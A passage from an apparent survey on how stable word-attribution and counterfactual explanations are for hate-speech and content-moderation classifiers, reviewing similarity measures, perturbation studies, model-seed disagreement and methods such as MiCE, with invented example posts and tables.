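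A moderation team that adopted the same cutoff would explain a choice between hate and offensive only if the higher-scoring label had at least 73% of the two labels' combined probability. The example post, at 52.5%, would get no explanation. The cutoff would keep the team from explaining rounding errors, but it would also exclude every post that is borderline because its two scores are nearly tied.

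## How much do explanations change when a post or a model changes slightly?

Suppose a change in punctuation slightly shifts the word scores of the example post, "these newcomers are parasites", but the classifier still labels it as hate. Whether the explanation counts as stable depends partly on how we compare the two sets of scores, since it can be stable by one common measure and unstable by another.

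### Comparing two explanations

Most researchers rank the words by score and compare the rankings. Jaccard overlap takes the top few words of each ranking and divides the number in both by the number in either. Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions of all the words. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, favour a third measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO). It compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and gives each step less weight than the one before:

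RBO = (1 − p) × sum over depths d of [p^(d−1) × (words shared by the two top-d lists) / d]

The setting p lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the comparison of the top words alone gets half the total weight.

The table below ranks the words of the example post by the size of their scores, before and after two invented punctuation changes. The RBO values use p = 0.5 and are scaled so that identical four-word lists score 1.

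| Explanation | Words in order of importance | Jaccard overlap of top two | Rank correlation | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | newcomers, parasites, these, are | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After edit A | parasites, newcomers, are, these | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| After edit B | newcomers, these, parasites, are | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Jaccard overlap shows no change in the explanation after edit A and a large change after edit B, while the other two measures show a larger change after A. If a moderator sees two highlighted words in no particular order, Jaccard overlap is the relevant measure. If the notice to the author names a single main reason, edit A did more harm, because it changed that reason from "newcomers" to "parasites".

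None of these measures uses the size of the scores, and a ranking by size also ignores their sign, which is essential in a contrastive attribution. If the score for "newcomers" went from +1.1 to −1.1, the word would count towards "offensive" instead of "hate", but the ranking would stay the same. A drop from +1.1 to +0.95 would put "parasites" first, even though the score had changed little. Tests of contrastive attributions should therefore report how far the scores moved.

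The choice of similarity measure matters on real text too. Burger and colleagues compare two explanations of a patient's description of heartburn, before and after an edit that replaced "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". The similarity of the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across nine measures. The lowest figure came from a version of Kendall's tau that, as they define it, counts the positions at which the two word lists differ. If one word moves from the bottom of a list to the top, every other word shifts down a place, and this measure counts every position as changed.

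### Does the prediction survive when more words come back?

A newer measure uses the word "stability" for something else. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, treat an explanation as a set of highlighted words and show the classifier only those. They then restore up to *r* of the hidden words and check whether the prediction changes. An explanation is "hard stable" if no such addition changes it. "Soft stability" asks how often the prediction survives:

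stability rate = share of all possible additions of up to *r* words, including none, that leave the prediction unchanged

Suppose the classifier adds up the word scores for the example post. Given only "newcomers", it chooses "hate" whichever other words are restored, so the stability rate is 1 for every *r*. Given only "parasites", it chooses "offensive". With *r* = 1 there are four possible sets, and only the one that adds "newcomers" changes the prediction, so the rate is 0.75. With *r* = 3 the rate falls to 0.5.

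"Parasites" alone produces the wrong label, even though the rate is 0.75. The rate compares each prediction with the prediction for the highlighted words, which may differ from the label of the full post, so a developer has to check separately whether the two match.

A long post has too many possible sets to try them all. Jin and colleagues show that random sampling is enough to estimate the rate, and that the number of samples needed does not depend on the post's length or the type of model. By their formula, 738 samples give an estimate within 0.05 of the true rate with 95% confidence. They also derive a guaranteed minimum for the rate, which gets weaker as the prediction for the highlighted words approaches a decision boundary. The full post may be much closer to a boundary than its highlighted words. The example post has a margin of 0.1, but "newcomers" alone has a margin of 1.1 over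 "offensive" and 0.9 over "neither".

Soft stability never recomputes the explanation. A high rate shows that the highlighted words are enough to keep the prediction the same, but replacing "these" with "those" in a post might still change the explanation.

### When should an explanation stay the same?

An edit that keeps both the meaning and the decision, such as replacing "these" with "those", should leave the explanation alone.

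An edit can also flip the decision without changing the post's meaning, as happened when "leeches" replaced "parasites". The classifier was inconsistent, but its explanation was stable because the hate-minus-offensive scores hardly changed. A large change in the scores would have pointed to a further problem, either in the explanation method or in how the classifier processes the two words.

If an edit changes a post's meaning, the classifier's reason for its label usually should change too. Suppose an author edits a post to say "it is cruel to call newcomers parasites" and the classifier still labels it hate because of "newcomers". An explanation that still highlights "newcomers" is faithful, and the lack of change suggests that the classifier ignored the rest of the sentence.

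Experiments on text have mostly tested edits that preserve both the meaning and the classifier's decision, because researchers discard any edit that changes the decision. This excludes few edits when the classifier is confident, but for a post with a margin of 0.1, it could exclude a large share of the edits that preserve meaning. The remaining edits would tend to be those that push the post away from the decision boundary. The published results may therefore make explanations of borderline posts look more stable than they are.

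### Rewording that keeps the label

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, replaced words with near-synonyms and kept only versions with the original label. They tested two explanation methods, integrated gradients and LIME, on film reviews and news articles. The models were DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), RoBERTa, and a BERT model with extra training to resist misleading edits. In one condition an algorithm chose the swaps that changed the explanation most, and in another the choice was random. The table gives the average rank correlation between the original and new explanations for sentences from film reviews, using integrated gradients:

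| Model | Under 10% of words, chosen swaps | Under 10% of words, random swaps | 40–50% of words, chosen swaps | 40–50% of words, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| BERT with extra training | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The random swaps better indicate how an ordinary author's rephrasing might affect an explanation. They changed the ranking noticeably, but much less than the chosen swaps did when few words were changed. The extra training did not produce stable explanations, but without results for an ordinary BERT model, it is unclear whether the training made them less stable.

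Near ties do not explain all of this instability, because RoBERTa's average confidence in the correct label stayed at 0.98 even after four swaps. DistilBERT's average fell from 0.97 to 0.82. In one case, changing "A sometimes tedious film" to "a occasionally exasperating flick" lowered its confidence in the negative label from 0.98 to 0.57. The explanation may have changed there because the sentence had moved close to the decision boundary. But "exasperating" is also a slightly different criticism from "tedious", so the explanation arguably should have changed a little.

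In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) argue that this experiment overstated LIME's instability because it gave LIME only 500 altered copies of each text to learn from and allowed swaps of the most important words, which naturally change the explanation. They first measured how much LIME's explanations varied on unedited text. When they changed the number of copies from the default of 5,000 to other values between 1,000 and 7,000, the explanations were on average 82% similar to the default ones for tweets, 84% for descriptions of symptoms and 71.5% for film reviews.

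They then swapped less important words and counted how many of the top words stayed at the top. These are the results for DistilBERT:

| Texts | Average length in tokens | Top words compared | Share kept, no edit | Share kept, random swaps | Share kept, chosen swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Tweets | 11 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

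In film reviews, LIME lost a quarter of the top words after the chosen swaps, but it lost 17% with no edit at all, so the swaps explain only part of the loss. Random swaps did not add to the 17%. On tweets, random swaps caused nearly as much loss as chosen ones. The rules allowed up to three swaps even in very short texts, which is a large part of an 11-word tweet, and the random swaps also preserved the meaning less well. Still, many posts that platforms moderate are about this short, so the tweets are the most relevant of the three datasets.

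The classifiers in the table predicted sentiment, illness or gender bias. Burger and colleagues also ran a smaller test in 2023 on 300 tweets that a classifier had labelled as hate speech. On average, 78% of a tweet's top two words stayed in the top two after chosen swaps. If no tweet lost both words, about 44% of the tweets lost one. They gave no figure for unedited tweets in this test, so some of the loss may again be LIME's own variation.

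The example is a tweet complaining that liberals want to dictate where Israeli Jews may live. Changing "think" to "thinking" moved "thinking", which is useless to a moderator as a reason, from fifth place to first, and "liberals" from first to second. The tweet already contained "thinking" once, and LIME removes every occurrence of a word together, so after the edit the score for "thinking" covered two words instead of one. This may account for part of its rise.

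### How much of the instability comes from the measure?

In the 2025 experiments, Burger and colleagues repeated the search for disruptive swaps with each of their similarity measures, again using LIME and DistilBERT. They counted an attempt as a success if the similarity of the explanations fell to a set threshold. How fragile the explanations appeared depended heavily on the measure. At a threshold of 50%, the success rate on tweets was 88% with Jaccard overlap, 40% with RBO at p = 0.5 and 7% with RBO at p = 0.9.

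One reason is that ordinary overlap treats "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated. If a swap replaces a highlighted word with a synonym, the word disappears from the list even when the explanation means the same thing. When Burger and colleagues gave partial credit for similar words, the success rate with Jaccard overlap fell from 88% to zero, while the rate with RBO at p = 0.5 stayed at 40%.

The correction is sensible for symptoms, but in content moderation it could hide important differences. It measures similarity by word embeddings, which tend to be close for words that appear in similar contexts. "Newcomers" and "immigrants" might score as quite similar, although a policy may protect one group and not the other. A moderation team would do better to have people who know the policy decide which words are interchangeable.

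All of these classifiers are small by current standards, but the problem may extend to newer systems. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that rewording a language model's prompt can shift attributions without changing the output, particularly when the prompt contains repetition.

### Spelling, dialect and the names of groups

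A misspelling can change an explanation because the model splits the word differently. Suppose "newcommers" becomes three pieces with contrastive scores of 0.9, −0.1 and 0.3. Their sum is 1.1, the same as the score for the correctly spelled word, but their average is 0.37, which would make "parasites" the highest-scoring word. Sinha and colleagues considered averaging the pieces but used the largest score instead, because pieces with opposite signs dilute an average. Adding the pieces' contrastive scores has the advantage of keeping the total across words the same.

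An explanation may change for a good reason when a post is rewritten in another dialect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research reporting that features of African-American English are more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of White-Aligned English (the paper's term). If the highlighted words changed from an insult to a dialect feature after such a rewrite, the explanation would have revealed that the classifier treats two ways of saying the same thing differently.

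Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They sent the services more than five million queries based on four datasets, swapped group names to see how the scores changed, and explained the scores with SHAP. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They tended to flag replies that opposed hate speech, reclaimed slurs, and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed hate speech phrased indirectly. Providers disclosed only two model dates, both in 2023, so newer versions may behave differently.

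The audit shows why a test of stability has to take the policy into account, although its evidence concerns the services' scores and what influences them, not whether explanations are stable. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in a hostile post changes the meaning, but a policy that protects religion should produce the same decision and the same explanation with the group's name changed. Replacing "Muslims" with "landlords" should usually change both the decision and the reason. Reclaimed slurs are harder because their meaning can depend on who is speaking, and a classifier that sees only the text will give the same explanation for the same words, whoever wrote them.

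### Equally accurate models that disagree

A platform can also change the model while the post stays the same. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the last part of the network and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions about as accurate as a publicly available model of the same type and compared those versions' decisions on four datasets.

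On 34.2% of the test posts, at least two of the 35 models disagreed. Adding models can raise this figure but not lower it, so the average disagreement rate between two models, 8.3%, is a better estimate of the risk that a single retraining would change a decision. On HateXplain, the figures were 31.9% and 8.4%. For a second set of 16 models, trained on other data, they were 23.9% and 6.9% overall.

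The models split less evenly than Gomez and colleagues suggest when they compare these decisions to a judge tossing a coin. On a typical contested post, about five of the 35 models disagreed with the rest. If each had tossed a coin, any two models would have disagreed half the time. Some of the disagreement also arises because the posts differ from the training data. The publicly available model was right on 83.4% of posts from ToxiGen, the dataset its developers had trained it on, but on only 67.8% of posts from HateXplain and 58.1% from DynaHate. On ToxiGen, two retrained models disagreed 6.8% of the time.

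The models disagreed more often about posts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed about some that the annotators had labeled unanimously. This supports distinguishing posts that are borderline for people from posts that are borderline for a model. Gomez and colleagues did not compare the models' explanations, so their results do not show whether these varied as much as the decisions.

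Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, did compare explanations, but only for texts on which two models agreed. The models differed only in the random initial weights of the layers added on top of a pretrained language model. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of financial headlines and film reviews, and the occupation described in a biography. For each text, they measured the Jaccard overlap of the top 25% of words. They also compared a trained model with an "untrained" one, in which the added layers still had random weights. The averages over four models and four datasets were:

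| Explanation method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

In a 20-word post, the top quarter is five words, and two lists that share four of them have an overlap of 0.67. Two nearly identical models therefore typically agreed on most of the top words, but not all. The second column is more worrying for the gradient methods, because their explanations of a trained model overlapped with those of an untrained model about as much as with those of a nearly identical trained one. Much of the agreement therefore cannot come from what the models learned about the task. KernelSHAP did much better on this comparison.

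Zafar and colleagues suggest that one cause is redundancy, since several words in a review may support the same label and a model can rely on any of them. Other methods may reduce the problem. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) reports that its own method, ALTI, gave more consistent explanations than gradient methods across ten BERT models with different initial weights. In *More Than Words* (2021), scoring whole sentences instead of words usually made explanations more stable, though not for every dataset and method. Scoring sentences would help little with one-sentence posts.

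Gomez and colleagues found the posts on which similar models disagree, while Zafar and colleagues left such texts out. This gap matters for borderline posts. Even two models that agree on a near tie could score the words in opposite ways. One might give "newcomers" +1.1 and "parasites" −1.0, and the other −1.0 and +1.1. Both would label the post as hate with a margin of 0.1, but the explanation given to the post's author would depend on which random seed the developer had used.

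A platform could reduce this dependence by running several models and averaging their logits. If each model's word scores add up to its logits, the average scores explain the combined decision. A majority vote is harder to explain because the average scores can favour the label that lost. For example, if three models have hate-minus-offensive margins of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5, two of them choose hate, but the average margin is −0.1, which favours offensive.

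### What would a direct test look like?

None of these experiments tested contrastive attributions on moderation posts with nearly tied scores. HateXplain would be a suitable starting point. Researchers could train a classifier on part of it and group the remaining posts by the margin between the hate and offensive scores, for example below 0.5, from 0.5 to 2, and above 2. They should also record the annotators' votes, to distinguish near ties in the scores from disagreement among people.

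Several people would write paraphrases of each post, and others who know the policy would confirm that the meaning had not changed. An automatic similarity score might miss a change in meaning, such as when "exasperating" replaces "tedious" or "immigrants" replaces "newcomers". Paraphrases that flip the classifier's decision should stay in the data as a separate group, because they are the cases that matter most near the boundary.

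For each version, the researchers would compute one explanation that always uses hate minus offensive and another that subtracts the runner-up from the winning label. Comparing the two would show how much of the apparent instability comes from a change of foil. They could also contrast hate with "neither" for the same posts. Many of these posts would be nearly tied in one contrast but not in the other, so differences in topic or length could not explain the result.

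Contrastive scores need to be compared with ordinary attributions of the hate logit, because taking a difference can make scores more or less stable. "Parasites" has a score of 1.6 for hate and 2.6 for offensive, so its contrastive score is −1.0. If a paraphrase raises both scores by 0.2, the contrastive score doesn't change. If it raises one by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2, the contrastive score changes by 0.4. If the two changes are independent and similar in size, the contrastive score will typically change by about 1.4 times as much as either.

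The main measure could be the total change in the word scores, divided by their total size before the edit rather than by the margin. When a paraphrase changes the number of words, the people who checked it could match the corresponding phrases. Rerunning each explanation on the unedited post would show how much variation comes from the method alone. Repeating the whole test with several random seeds would show how much comes from the model.

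If the scores changed no more for near ties than for clear cases, but the labels flipped more often, the problem would be the classifier's decision, and moderators could still use the explanation to see which words favored each label. If the contrastive scores changed much more near a tie but the ordinary scores did not, a platform would have good reason to withhold contrastive explanations for those posts. The test should also include edits that change a post's target or reverse its point, because otherwise a method that highlighted the same words regardless of meaning would do perfectly on the test.

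## Does the smallest edit that reverses a decision give a better reason?

Word scores are hard to check because they summarize how a model behaves on many texts that the reader never sees. A counterfactual explanation is a single text that the reader can see, a slightly edited post that gets the foil instead of the original label. If a classifier labels "these newcomers are parasites" as hate and "these landlords are parasites" as offensive, anyone with access to the classifier can run both posts and confirm the difference. It is harder to know whether this edit gives a good reason for the decision when many other edits would also have reversed it.

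### From deleting words to replacing them

The simplest approach is to delete words until the label changes, as does a method from 2014 listed in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024). With the invented word scores from earlier sections, deletion gives these results:

| Text | Hate | Offensive | Neither | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| these newcomers are parasites | 2.9 | 2.8 | −0.4 | Hate |
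| these are parasites | 1.7 | 2.7 | −0.7 | Offensive |
| these newcomers are | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Hate |
| these are | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Neither |

As before, deleting "newcomers" alone changes the label from "hate" to "offensive", while deleting "parasites" alone leaves it at "hate". Changing the label to "neither" requires deleting both words, so the smallest edit depends on the foil, just as an attribution does.

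*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduces a method that replaces words instead of deleting them, because deletion can leave unnatural fragments. MiCE adds a second language model, the editor, which is a version of Google's T5. The editor first learns what texts with each label look like. For every training text, MiCE masks the 20% to 55% of words with the largest gradients for the text's label and puts the label in front, and the editor learns to restore the missing words. After such training on moderation data, it would tend to fill the blank in "offensive: these newcomers are ___" with words from offensive posts.

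To find an edit, MiCE then masks the words with the largest gradients, puts the foil in front of the text and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps. The classifier labels each result. If it labels any of them as the foil, MiCE tries masking less of the text; otherwise it masks more, up to 55%. MiCE keeps the three candidates to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the foil, and can edit those again for up to three rounds.

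### How small is a minimal edit?

Ross and her co-authors judge the edits by three measures. The flip rate is the share of texts for which MiCE finds an edit that gets the foil. The other two are:

edit size = words inserted, deleted or replaced / words in the original

fluency = a language model's average error in predicting the words of the edited text / its average error on the original

A fluency of 1 means that the edited text is about as predictable as the original. They tested MiCE on RoBERTa classifiers, always using the runner-up label as the foil:

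| Task | Flip rate | Edit size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroup messages, six topics | 99.2% | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 0.331 | 0.981 |

MiCE's edits were fluent and nearly always worked, but they were not very small. The reviews averaged about 230 tokens, so an edit of 17% changes roughly 40 words, and a reader still has to work out which changes mattered. MiCE doesn't guarantee that all of them did, because it never checks whether part of an edit would have been enough. Giving the editor the target label made the edits much smaller. Without labels in either stage, the average size rose to 36.9%.

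The edits were most useful when analyzed together. MiCE flipped the label of one enthusiastic review to negative by changing its rating from 7/10 to 4/10. Ross and colleagues then took 902 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5% of the text and counted which words it removed or inserted unusually often. Numerical ratings were prominent among them, so the classifier had apparently learned to use the score and could disregard the rest of the review. A moderation team could run the same count on posts near the boundary between hate and offensive. If most edits replaced the name of a group but kept the insult, the team would know that the classifier relies on group names, even if no single edit gave a convincing reason.

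### Hate speech in Chilean Spanish

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, Benoit Cea (2026) extended MiCE to other languages and tested it on a moderation task, using a dataset of about 4,500 Chilean tweets that people had labelled as hate or not hate. The classifier was BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, and the editor was a small multilingual T5.

Editing reversed the label of 99.2% to 99.8% of the tweets, depending on the settings, and most settings took about five seconds per tweet. But the edited tweets read less naturally. Benoit Cea measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. The original tweets averaged 1,072 and the edited ones between 1,443 and 2,575. The setting that averaged 1,443 on 1,000 tweets had averaged 659 on a sample of 100, so a few very odd texts may be strongly affecting the averages.

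The flip rate shows that the method can change the classifier's decisions on informal Spanish, but not that the edits explain those decisions. Benoit Cea reports no edit sizes for the tweets and asked nobody to judge the results, so we can't tell whether an edit removed the hatred from a tweet or merely rephrased it. The classifier also had no "offensive" label, so the experiment did not cover the choice between hate speech and offensive language.

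The thesis also adapts MiCE to multi-label models by looking for an edit that switches off the label with the highest probability. Benoit Cea tested this on Spanish radiology reports with three possible findings, such as nodules or cysts. Ranking words by the direction of their effect as well as its size gave flip rates of 98.5% to 99.7%, compared with 85.6% to 99.7% for the standard ranking. The thesis explains the new ranking inconsistently. Under its formula, the words that most support the label are masked last, but the discussion of the results attributes the improvement to masking those words.

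Removing a label can take a much larger edit than replacing it with another. Suppose a multi-label model gives the example post the same logits and applies every label whose logit is above zero. Deleting "newcomers" leaves the hate logit at 1.7, and deleting "parasites" as well leaves it at 0.1. With deletions alone, the hate label disappears only when "these" is deleted too, leaving just "are". That is a three-word edit, compared with the one-word edit needed to replace hate with another label.

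### Marking only the differences that matter

An edited post may contain changes that had nothing to do with the new label. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) developed a way to separate such changes from the relevant ones in images. For each pair of classes, they trained a cycle-GAN, a pair of networks that translate images of one class into the other and back. They kept a translated image only if the classifier gave the new class a probability of at least 0.8.

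They then attributed the change of class to the differences between the two images. In the version based on integrated gradients, the original image takes the place of the usual blank baseline:

score of a pixel = (its value in the counterpart − its value in the original) × average gradient of the new class's score along the path between them

Finally, they tested the scores by copying only the highest-scoring regions of the original image into the counterpart. If those regions separate the two classes, the classifier should return to its original label. An attribution is better if fewer copied pixels are enough to restore that label.

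Methods were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for restoring the label with fewer pixels, and the discriminative version of every method beat the ordinary one. The hardest real images showed synapses from fruit-fly brains, which the classifier could sort by neurotransmitter although human experts could not. On these images, the best discriminative method scored 0.79, the best ordinary one 0.61 and random regions 0.41. The attribution step added less than these figures suggest, because a good counterpart image accounts for much of the score by itself. Marking wherever the two images differed scored 0.63 on the synapses and tied with the best method at 0.84 on handwritten digits.

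The same test is easy to follow on the example post. Suppose its offensive counterpart is "these landlords are pests", to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.80 for offensive:

| Text | Hate | Offensive | Hate minus offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| these newcomers are parasites | 2.9 | 2.8 | +0.1 |
| these landlords are pests | 1.6 | 3.1 | −1.5 |
| these newcomers are pests | 2.8 | 2.7 | +0.1 |
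| these landlords are parasites | 1.7 | 3.2 | −1.5 |

Copying "newcomers" into the counterpart restores the hate label, while copying "parasites" changes nothing. The target therefore accounts for the whole difference of 1.6 between the two posts. The misleading contrastive score of −1.0 for "parasites" disappears here because the counterpart contains an equally strong insult. But if the counterpart had kept "newcomers" and softened the insult, "parasites" would have accounted for the whole difference.

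Eckstein and colleagues worked only with images, and several steps would have to change for text. An editor like the one in MiCE could write the counterparts, and since it takes the target label as an input, one editor could serve every pair of labels. A post and its counterpart can differ in length and word order, so someone has to decide which phrases correspond, whereas pixels in two images match by position. Copying a phrase from one post to the other may also break the grammar. But the two posts usually differ in only a few places, so a program can try every combination without gradients. For example, three differing phrases give eight versions to test.

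Eckstein and colleagues discarded every image whose translation failed and warn that this may bias the results. For borderline text posts, a strict threshold would help to avoid arbitrary counterparts by ruling out those that barely cross the boundary, but it might leave some posts without an explanation.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

"Important" can mean that the decision would change without a word, or that the word is enough to produce the decision whatever else the post contains. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, call these properties necessity and sufficiency and measure both by looking for counterfactuals:

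necessity = reversing edits found when only this feature may change / edits requested

sufficiency = (reversing edits found when everything may change − reversing edits found when this feature must stay) / edits requested

Unlike in the deletion test of the same name, a high sufficiency score is good here.

Whether a word is necessary or sufficient for a decision depends on which edits are allowed. If only deletions are allowed, "newcomers" is both necessary and sufficient for the hate label in the example post, because deleting it always removes the label and no combination of other deletions does. "Parasites" is neither. If replacements are allowed, keeping "newcomers" no longer guarantees the hate label, and the choice of insult matters. As an earlier section showed, replacing "parasites" with "leeches" changes the label to offensive. "Newcomers" may also be less necessary than it looked,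 since "these refugees are parasites" would presumably still be labeled hate.

Mothilal and Tan used these measures to check LIME and SHAP on models that predict income or credit risk. On German credit data with 20 features, changing only one of the three top-ranked features reversed the decision less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the remaining features could almost always reverse it. Holding a top-ranked feature fixed rarely prevented a reversal. This is tabular data about borrowers, not posts, but the results show that a feature can have a high attribution score without having either property.

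In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to hate speech. They replaced parts of a post with text from a language model that they had trained only on harmless posts. To measure a word's necessity, they replaced it, alone or with others, and recorded how often the label changed. To measure its sufficiency, they kept the word and replaced other parts. Using three datasets, they trained three BERT classifiers to detect hate speech and three to detect abuse in general. They then explained these classifiers' decisions on plainly hateful test sentences about women and Muslims.

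A group's name should be more necessary for a hate speech label than for an abuse label, because abuse can have any target. Five of the six comparisons fit this expectation. In one dataset, the word for women had a necessity of 0.82 for the hate classifier and 0.54 for the abuse classifier. The exception was the word for women in Davidson and colleagues' data, which had a necessity of 0.58 for hate and 0.82 for abuse.

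The scores also predicted the classifiers' mistakes. For one hate classifier, the word for Muslims had a sufficiency of 0.81 and the word for women had 0.29. That classifier wrongly flagged 78% of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims, but only 2% of those about women. Low necessity was a sign of the opposite fault, reacting to hostile language whatever its target. The abuse classifier with the lowest necessity scores flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as one expressing dislike of cauliflower.

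One HateCheck test sentence, "Artists are parasites to our society", is very close to the example post. HateCheck labels it as not hateful because artists are not a protected group. The hate classifier trained on the Davidson data flagged 37% of abuse aimed at unprotected groups such as artists. Another hate classifier, for which group names had a necessity of 0.96 or more, flagged only 2%. A team that wants its classifier to separate hate from offence by the target should therefore check that group names have high necessity and low sufficiency. Balkır and colleagues explained clear cases and binary decisions, so the scores of borderline posts may be harder to interpret.

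### Many short edits near a boundary

The closer a post is to the boundary, the more edits will reverse its label. Suppose each word of the example post has 1,000 possible replacements, and their effects on the margin are spread evenly from −2 to +2. Then 1,900 of the 4,000 one-word edits reverse the decision at a margin of 0.1. Only 500 would if the margin were 1.5, and none would if it were 3.

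All of those 1,900 edits have the same size, 0.25, so choosing the smallest does not narrow them down. The edit that the post's author sees depends on the order in which the program masks words and on which replacements the editor samples. A second run could return a different edit and suggest a different reason, even if the word scores were stable.

An invented model from Mothilal and Tan shows how a weak feature can become a reason in this way. The model outputs yes if 0.45 × *a* + 0.1 × *b* is at least 0.5, and both features are 1, so the total is 0.55. Attribution methods attribute most of the output to *a*. But lowering *b* from 1 to 0.49 reverses the decision, and so does lowering *a* from 1 to 0.88. If the total were well above the threshold, lowering *b* alone could not reverse the decision.

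Edits to real texts also vary. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those of people who had rewritten 76 film reviews to reverse their meaning. The edits were similar in average size, 0.179 for MiCE and 0.149 for people, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. This is partly because MiCE only had to change the classifier's label, not the review's meaning. Ross and colleagues also infer that a single text may have several informative edits.

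Another weakness of small edits is that they tend to end up just across the boundary. The "leeches" version has a margin of 0.1 in favour of offensive, so it is as borderline as the original. An author who followed the explanation and reposted the edited text could see it deleted after the next retraining. *CREST* (2023) reports that optimizing directly for closeness, as MiCE does, can make counterfactuals less valid, fluent and varied. A platform could ask for the smallest edit that reaches a margin of, say, 1. That would exclude "leeches" and still admit "these landlords are parasites", though some posts would need larger edits.

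### Edits that change the meaning, and edits that hide the abuse

The edits that reverse a decision can have very different implications for a moderator. The table assumes that all of these versions get the label "offensive":

| Edited post | What changed | What a moderator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| these landlords are parasites | The target | The decision depends on who the newcomers are |
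| these newcomers are annoying | The severity | A milder complaint would have got a milder label |
| these newcomers are leeches | Almost nothing | The classifier treats similar insults differently |
| these newc0mers are parasites | The spelling | The classifier is easy to evade |

The first two edits change the meaning in ways that might matter under a policy, so they can serve as reasons for the label. The other two leave the abuse intact and reveal faults in the classifier. Edit size doesn't distinguish the two kinds, and neither does fluency, because "leeches" fits the sentence as well as "annoying" does.

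An edit can also change too much to explain the decision. Several newer methods use a language model to write the edit. *FitCF* (2025), for example, gives the model a list of important words and requests minimal changes. The sample edit in the prompt of *Macro* (2026) turns "Trust in God and do not be afraid" into advice to be kind and forgive people, which changes the label from faith to recommendation. Because the whole sentence is new, comparing the two doesn't show which words made the first one count as faith. *iFlip* (2026) gives the model feedback on earlier attempts, but a revision can be worse than the one before. In one case, the second attempt got the intended label, but the third lost it by restoring the original scene. Language models can also write such edits for their own decisions, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which raises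 the separate question of whether they can predict their own behaviour.

Edits that hide abuse are also a security problem. Ross and colleagues warn that someone could use MiCE to make hateful posts that slip past a toxicity classifier. A platform that sent users the smallest reversing edit would show abusive users how to do this. It could show the edits only to staff, but then a user would not learn that writing "leeches" would have avoided deletion, and that fact is strong evidence that the decision was arbitrary. A reasonable compromise is to show the edits to the moderator who hears the appeal and require that moderator to judge the post afresh.

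The usual reply to the charge of arbitrariness is to show several different counterfactuals. DiCE, one of the methods that Mothilal and Tan tested, searches for a whole set at once. It scores edits higher if they get the desired label, stay close to the original, and differ from one another. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, use several counterfactuals as landmarks. Their program generates texts between the landmarks and the original, keeps the closest ones on each side of the boundary, and fits a simple model to them to obtain word scores. These scores depend less on any single edit, but Cai and colleagues assume a classifier with only two labels.

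A varied set of counterfactuals can mislead readers. Mothilal and Tan also scored each feature by how often DiCE changed it. On the German credit data, two features came first in 98% of cases, but LIME ranked them 13th and 18th out of 20. The more counterfactuals a program must find, the more often it changes features with little weight, so a frequently changed feature may only be one more way to cross the decision boundary. For the example post, a set of ten edits might include six trivial rewordings, and a reader could conclude that the decision had no real reason.

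A moderator would learn more from a few edits chosen for what they change than from the smallest edit that reverses the label. One could replace the target with a group that the policy does not protect, another could soften the insult, and a third could reword the post without changing its meaning. If only the first reverses the label, the moderator should find out who the newcomers are. If the rewording also reverses it, the moderator should give little weight to the classifier's choice between hate and offensive, and decide from the post and its context.

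## Are the reasons written by language-model moderators more dependable?

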